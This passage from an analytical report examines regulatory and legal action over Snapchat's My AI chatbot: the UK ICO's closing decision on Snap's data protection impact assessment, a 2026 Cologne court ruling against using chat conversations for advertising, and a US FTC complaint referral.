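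The finding about November was enough to rule out the proposed order. Snap had redone and submitted the DPIA, and the decision confirmed that it complied, so there was no failure left for an enforcement notice to correct.

Fines and reprimands (formal criticisms with no direct legal effect) are different, as Boardman pointed out, because they concern past conduct. The ICO could still have penalised a bad DPIA from February even if the one in November was good. It announced no penalty and did not explain why in its decision.

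The ICO also left most questions about My AI open. Snap relied on consent, contract and legitimate interests as its legal grounds for processing, and on explicit consent or substantial public interest for special category data. The ICO checked that Snap had stated these grounds but did not assess whether they were valid. It checked that Snap had listed its retention periods but did not decide whether they were too long. It made no finding on Snap's claims about what users expect, and wrote that its decision did not endorse Snap's conclusions about how generative AI affects the data people share.

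Some accounts went further than the decision. The law firm Burges Salmon reported in *Snap's 'My AI' Chatbot* that the ICO had found that Snap had "adequately ensured" My AI's compliance with data protection law. Malcolm Dowden, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Snapchat case a blueprint for regulator engagement on AI*, was closer to the text when he said that the decision did not give My AI an "unequivocal 'all clear'".

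Snap said it was pleased that the ICO had accepted that it "put in place appropriate measures", Turner reports in *What's Happening With ICO's Investigation Into Snapchat's 'My AI'?* The ICO had said in its announcement that Snap had demonstrated "appropriate mitigations", but its full decision is more guarded. In it, the ICO confirmed that Snap had identified and introduced measures for teenagers but reported no test of how well they worked. Snap also accepted that its assessment "could have been more clearly documented" and said it had changed its procedures worldwide.

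### A model of engagement or a duty met late

Dowden thought the case showed how "proactive and constructive engagement" with the regulator could protect users and help a company to introduce new technology without sanctions. According to Pinsent Masons, Snap did what the ICO told it to do, but also changed the regulator's mind about which company was the controller and about the duty to consult. Other companies also benefited because the ICO had published an unusually detailed explanation of what it expects in a DPIA.

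However, "proactive" overstates Snap's conduct before October 2023. Snap approached the ICO only after the launch and resisted handing over its DPIAs. It produced the Fifth DPIA only after the ICO threatened to suspend the chatbot. The case is therefore better evidence that a preliminary notice can work than that voluntary engagement works.

The outcome can also be read as a failure of enforcement. Snap had to have an adequate DPIA before 27 February 2023, and the first one the ICO accepted came almost nine months later. Snap never had to withdraw My AI in the meantime and received no penalty. The trade publication Decision Marketing took this view in its headline, *ICO steps up GenAI warning despite Snapchat let off*. Morgan and colleagues observed that the preliminary notice had given Snap a "checklist" for the Fifth DPIA, though they thought the whole process a "rather protracted and expensive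 way" to produce one.

A company might conclude from this that it can launch first and wait for the regulator to identify the gaps. It would risk legal costs, bad publicity and a suspension, but a more careful competitor would have to delay its launch to complete the assessment. Ohrvik-Stott, Killock and delli Santi (2024), in the *ICO Alternative Annual Report*, a critique for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, argued that weak enforcement on AI gives companies that break the rules this kind of unfair advantage. They counted only three recent ICO enforcement interventions on AI, including the Snap notice, which they noted was "only preliminary".

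Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues contrasted the ICO with the Italian regulator, which banned ChatGPT by emergency order in March 2023 until OpenAI had satisfied its concerns. They wanted the ICO to impose similar temporary bans on high-risk technologies. The proposed order against Snap would have had much the same effect, but the ICO gave Snap time to comply before the order came into force. This avoided interrupting the service for users, but it left teenagers with a chatbot whose risks, in the ICO's provisional view, Snap had not properly assessed.

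Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues also thought that defeats in court had made the ICO cautious. In April 2024, a month before the Snap decision, the ICO lost an appeal over parts of an enforcement notice against the credit reference company Experian. Nothing in the Snap decision suggests that this influenced the outcome. In any case, Snap would have had a strong argument against an order to redo a DPIA that it had already redone.

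When the ICO closed the case, it said it would continue to monitor My AI. In the announcement, Almond warned other companies to assess and reduce risks "before bringing products to market", and said the ICO would use all its enforcement powers, including fines. In the financial year 2024-25, however, the ICO issued no enforcement notices under the UK GDPR, and its investigations under that law fell from 285 to 43, according to Erdos (2025), in *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024-25*. This record gave other companies less reason to fear an order if they launched a product without a proper DPIA, though it does not show that the ICO should have treated Snap differently.

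## Later action on My AI and the questions the ICO did not decide (2025 and 2026)

The ICO closed its case without ruling on whether Snap had a legal basis for using people's conversations with My AI. The regional court in Cologne, Germany (Landgericht Köln, 2026) answered part of that question on 17 September 2026, when it ruled that Snap had no legal basis for using the conversations to choose advertisements. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had referred a complaint about the chatbot to the Justice Department in January 2025.

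### The German lawsuit and the three prohibitions

The Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband (vzbv), the umbrella body for Germany's 16 regional consumer advice centres and 29 other consumer associations, brought the German case. It sent Snap a warning letter on 24 October 2023, less than three weeks after the ICO's preliminary notice, and sued the following March, as Rijo reported in *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats* (2026). Two German data protection authorities gave the court written statements, and the judges adopted reasoning from both.

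The defendant was Snap Group Limited, the London subsidiary with which German users of Snapchat have their contract. The court upheld the claim in full and prohibited the company from:

- processing personal data collected through My AI for advertising without a legal basis, in the way described in the pop-up that users see before they first use the chatbot;
- obtaining consent to the use of personal data for advertising through boxes that it has ticked in advance;
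- preselecting "alcohol" and "gambling" as advertising topics in the accounts of minors, while telling them that they can switch the topics off to see fewer such advertisements.

Each prohibition covers only the practice shown in the screenshot it refers to. Snap can keep offering My AI in Germany, and it could keep using the conversations for advertising if it obtained valid consent.

Snap faces a penalty of up to €250,000 for each future breach, or detention of its board members for up to six months. For its past conduct, it has to pay only the costs of the case and €242.99 for the warning letter. The judgment therefore works more like an ICO enforcement notice than a fine.

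Der Spiegel reported that Snap planned to contest the judgment, according to Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Gericht sieht Rechtsverstöße beim Messengerdienst Snapchat* (2026). The judgment was not yet final when that article appeared on 15 October, but vzbv can enforce the three prohibitions in the meantime if it deposits €20,000 as security.

### Why the court required explicit consent

The court's reasoning depends on how two articles of the EU's GDPR relate. Article 6 lists the ordinary legal grounds for processing personal data, including consent and the company's "legitimate interests". Article 9 prohibits processing special category data unless a narrower exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. In *LG Köln*, the lawyer Föhlisch quotes the court's view that a company cannot rely on Article 6 if no Article 9 exception applies. The court applied this even where a company collects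 special category and ordinary data together, citing a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice against Meta, the owner of Facebook.

This rule is hard for a chatbot company to follow because one conversation can move from homework to an illness within a few messages, and the company cannot know in advance which message will contain health data. If the company uses the whole conversation for advertising, it needs a legal basis that covers the most sensitive part.

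The court then considered whether Article 9 applies to people's use of My AI. It found that users can easily send the chatbot sensitive information and that Snap encourages them to do so. On first use, people see a message saying they can ask My AI all sorts of questions, which the court read as an invitation to share personal information. That reads a lot into a fairly ordinary greeting, but the court did not rely on it alone. Snapchat is open to users from the age of 13, and the judges thought teenagers were more likely to share sensitive data because they are less aware of the dangers.

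Snap told the court that it uses the text of people's queries to decide whether to show an advertisement in My AI and which one to show, according to *LG Köln zu KI-Chatbot* (2026) on the German data protection blog de lege data. Snap's terms of service and privacy policy also provided for personalised advertising. On this basis, the court concluded that Snap was processing special category data for advertising and needed explicit consent. Snap had not claimed to have that consent, and the court found no other exception that applied.

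### Snap's defences

Snap Group Limited argued that it was the wrong defendant because only its American parent, Snap Inc., collected the data. The court rejected this argument because the subsidiary's terms of service gave it extensive rights to use what people submit. The court held that these rights made it at least a joint controller, meaning a company that shares the decisions about the data and the legal responsibility for them.

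Snap said that it processed only non-sensitive data for advertising and that the advertisements were merely contextual, which normally means that they match the current conversation and do not draw on a profile of the user. It also said that it did not intend to collect sensitive data and advised people not to share any. Snap argued that people who shared it anyway were imposing it on the company.

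The court replied that Article 9 applies whether or not a company wants the data. It also thought Snap had indirectly admitted processing sensitive data by making this argument. Snap's advice to users was on a page about privacy in individual products, within its online "Privacy and Safety Hub". The judges called the advice a non-binding recommendation and assumed most users would never see it.

Snap also relied on legitimate interests. The court had already excluded this ground for special category data, but it explained why it would also fail under Article 6. EU law requires companies to tell users what their legitimate interests are when they collect users' data, and Snap had not done this. The judges also doubted that Snap's interests would outweigh those of such young users. Tapping "OK" on the pop-up did not count as consent either.

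The other two prohibitions concern settings elsewhere in Snapchat. Snap had pre-ticked three boxes that allowed different kinds of targeted advertising, including advertising based on users' other activities. Snap described the boxes as a way for people to object to the processing, but the court treated them as an attempt to obtain consent, for which users must take an active step.

In a separate menu of interests, Snap had preselected alcohol and gambling, even for minors. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Snapchat darf KI-Chatdaten nicht einfach für Werbung nutzen* (2026) reports that a spokeswoman told Der Spiegel that Snap had never allowed advertisements for alcohol or gambling to reach minors. The court held that the preselection created enough of a risk that Snap would show minors such advertisements, and it did not require proof that any minor had seen one.

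vzbv had also tested My AI by posing as a 14-year-old girl and asking for the best cocktail. According to vzbv, the chatbot named the mojito, the margarita and the piña colada and suggested trying them. Snap said that such replies were answers to users' questions and not advertising, and the court left the point open. The exchange is still relevant to the ICO's case, because Snap's Fifth DPIA relied on telling OpenAI's model to respond suitably to teenagers on subjects such as alcohol. However, vzbv may have carried out the test before Snap wrote the Fifth DPIA.

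### Did the court read Article 9 too broadly?

The lawyer Sebastian Laoutoumai criticised the reasoning in Löffel Abrar's *Art. 9 DSGVO und KI-Chatbots*. Laoutoumai argues that the Meta judgment settled when data count as sensitive, which is an objective question, but not necessarily when a company "collects" such data, which may require some intention or action by the company. The data protection authority of the German state of Saarland once took a similar view, writing that a company does not collect data that others force on it if it does not intend to process them.

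The objection has a practical basis. Customers mention illnesses in support emails, and applicants mention disabilities in cover letters. If Article 9 applied in full to every text box that might receive such a remark, almost every organisation would have to find an exception for messages it never asked for.

But the objection would probably not have helped Snap. Laoutoumai criticises the court's reasoning more than its result, and accepts that a company becomes responsible for unsolicited data once it deliberately processes them further. Snap said it used people's queries to select advertisements, which goes further than a shop does when it merely answers an unexpected email about a customer's illness.

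### How the judgment compares with the ICO's decision

The two authorities examined the same chatbot under closely related laws but answered different questions.

| Point | ICO, May 2024 | Cologne court, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Had Snap properly assessed the risks of My AI? | Did Snap have a legal basis for using conversations for advertising? |
| Snap Group Limited | Not a controller | At least a joint controller |
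| Special category data | Snap had assessed the risk and rated what remained as medium | Snap needed explicit consent and did not have it |
| Warning not to share sensitive data | Snap put it back in the pop-up during the case | Advice on a support page was not enough |
| Outcome | No order | Three prohibitions, with penalties for future breaches |

The results are compatible because a company can produce a good DPIA, one that accurately describes its use of sensitive data, rates the risks sensibly and lists its legal grounds, even if one of those grounds is invalid. The ICO's approval of the Fifth DPIA was therefore not evidence that Snap could lawfully use the conversations for advertising.

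Snap also took different positions in the two cases. In the Fifth DPIA, it wrote that users would probably share special category data and named explicit consent as one of its grounds for processing it. In Cologne, it argued that it processed only non-sensitive data, and it did not claim to have explicit consent. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the German case concerned only advertising while the DPIA covered the whole service. But the ICO might have noticed the problem if it had asked Snap to show how and when users gave explicit consent.

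The ICO and the Cologne court disagreed more directly about Snap Group Limited. The ICO had looked at who decided to introduce My AI, while the court looked at the rights the subsidiary had reserved in its contract with users. The court's approach makes it easier to sue the company that users deal with, although that company may have had no say in how the chatbot works.

The dispute over the warning also shows the limits of what the ICO achieved. Snap had restored the warning to the pop-up in December 2023, but the German pop-up reproduced in the Landgericht Köln's judgment has no warning about sensitive information. vzbv may have taken the screenshot before the change, or Snap may not have made the change in Germany. Either way, a warning would not have been enough under the court's reasoning, because advice not to share sensitive data does not replace explicit consent to their use.

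A German court applying EU law does not bind the ICO's successor or any UK court. The EU Court of Justice's 2023 judgment against Meta does not bind British judges either, because it came after Brexit, though they may take it into account. But Article 9 of the UK GDPR contains the same basic prohibition, so someone challenging My AI's advertising in the UK could make the same argument. The rules on children's consent differ. Ramona Pop, who leads vzbv, said users under 16 need their parents' agreement, whereas children in the UK can consent to online services themselves from age 13.

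### The American complaint

On 16 January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, announced in its *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025) that it had referred a complaint against Snap to the Justice Department. The complaint concerned My AI and "the allegedly resulting risks and harms to young users". The investigation grew out of a check on whether Snap was complying with a 2014 settlement over earlier violations of Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC said it had reason to believe that Snap was breaking the law or was about to.

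The FTC did not publish the complaint or say what the harms were. It said that it does not usually announce referrals, but that announcing this one was in the public interest. The FTC gave even less detail than the ICO had when announcing the preliminary notice.

Andrew Ferguson, one of the agency's commissioners, objected the same day. In *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc*, Ferguson (2025) wrote that the complaint misinterpreted Section 5 and was in "direct conflict" with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. He had not taken part in what he called the "farcical" meeting that approved the referral, and he promised a fuller response if the Justice Department filed the complaint. The constitutional objection is hard to judge without the complaint's text. It would be stronger if the complaint were about what My AI says to teenagers than if it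 were about misleading claims Snap made to its customers.

Snap called the complaint inaccurate and said it identified no tangible harm. Four days after the referral, Donald Trump returned to the presidency and made Ferguson the FTC's chairman. It was up to the Justice Department to decide whether to sue, but the FTC, which had prepared the complaint, now had a chairman who did not support it.

The state of Utah sued Snap in June 2025 over the safety of young users, and its complaint included allegations about My AI.

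### Pressure and voluntary change in the UK

The British regulator has continued to seek changes from AI companies without always issuing formal orders. By October 2026 it had secured changes from ten AI developers. The Snap case ended similarly, but the regulator may not have put the same pressure on these developers, since Snap had faced a proposed suspension.

In February 2026 the ICO opened an investigation of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after people had used it to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. The investigation, which was still open that autumn, is a harder test for the regulator than the Snap case, which a new risk assessment settled. A new assessment would not undo the harm to someone whose image has already circulated, so the ICO would have less reason to close such a case merely because the company had since improved its procedures.

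In November 2026 the regulator also published a report on AI and advertising, two months after the Cologne court ruled against Snap on the same subject. Such a report can set out what the regulator expects of companies, but it is not a ruling on whether Snap's use of conversations with My AI is lawful in the UK.
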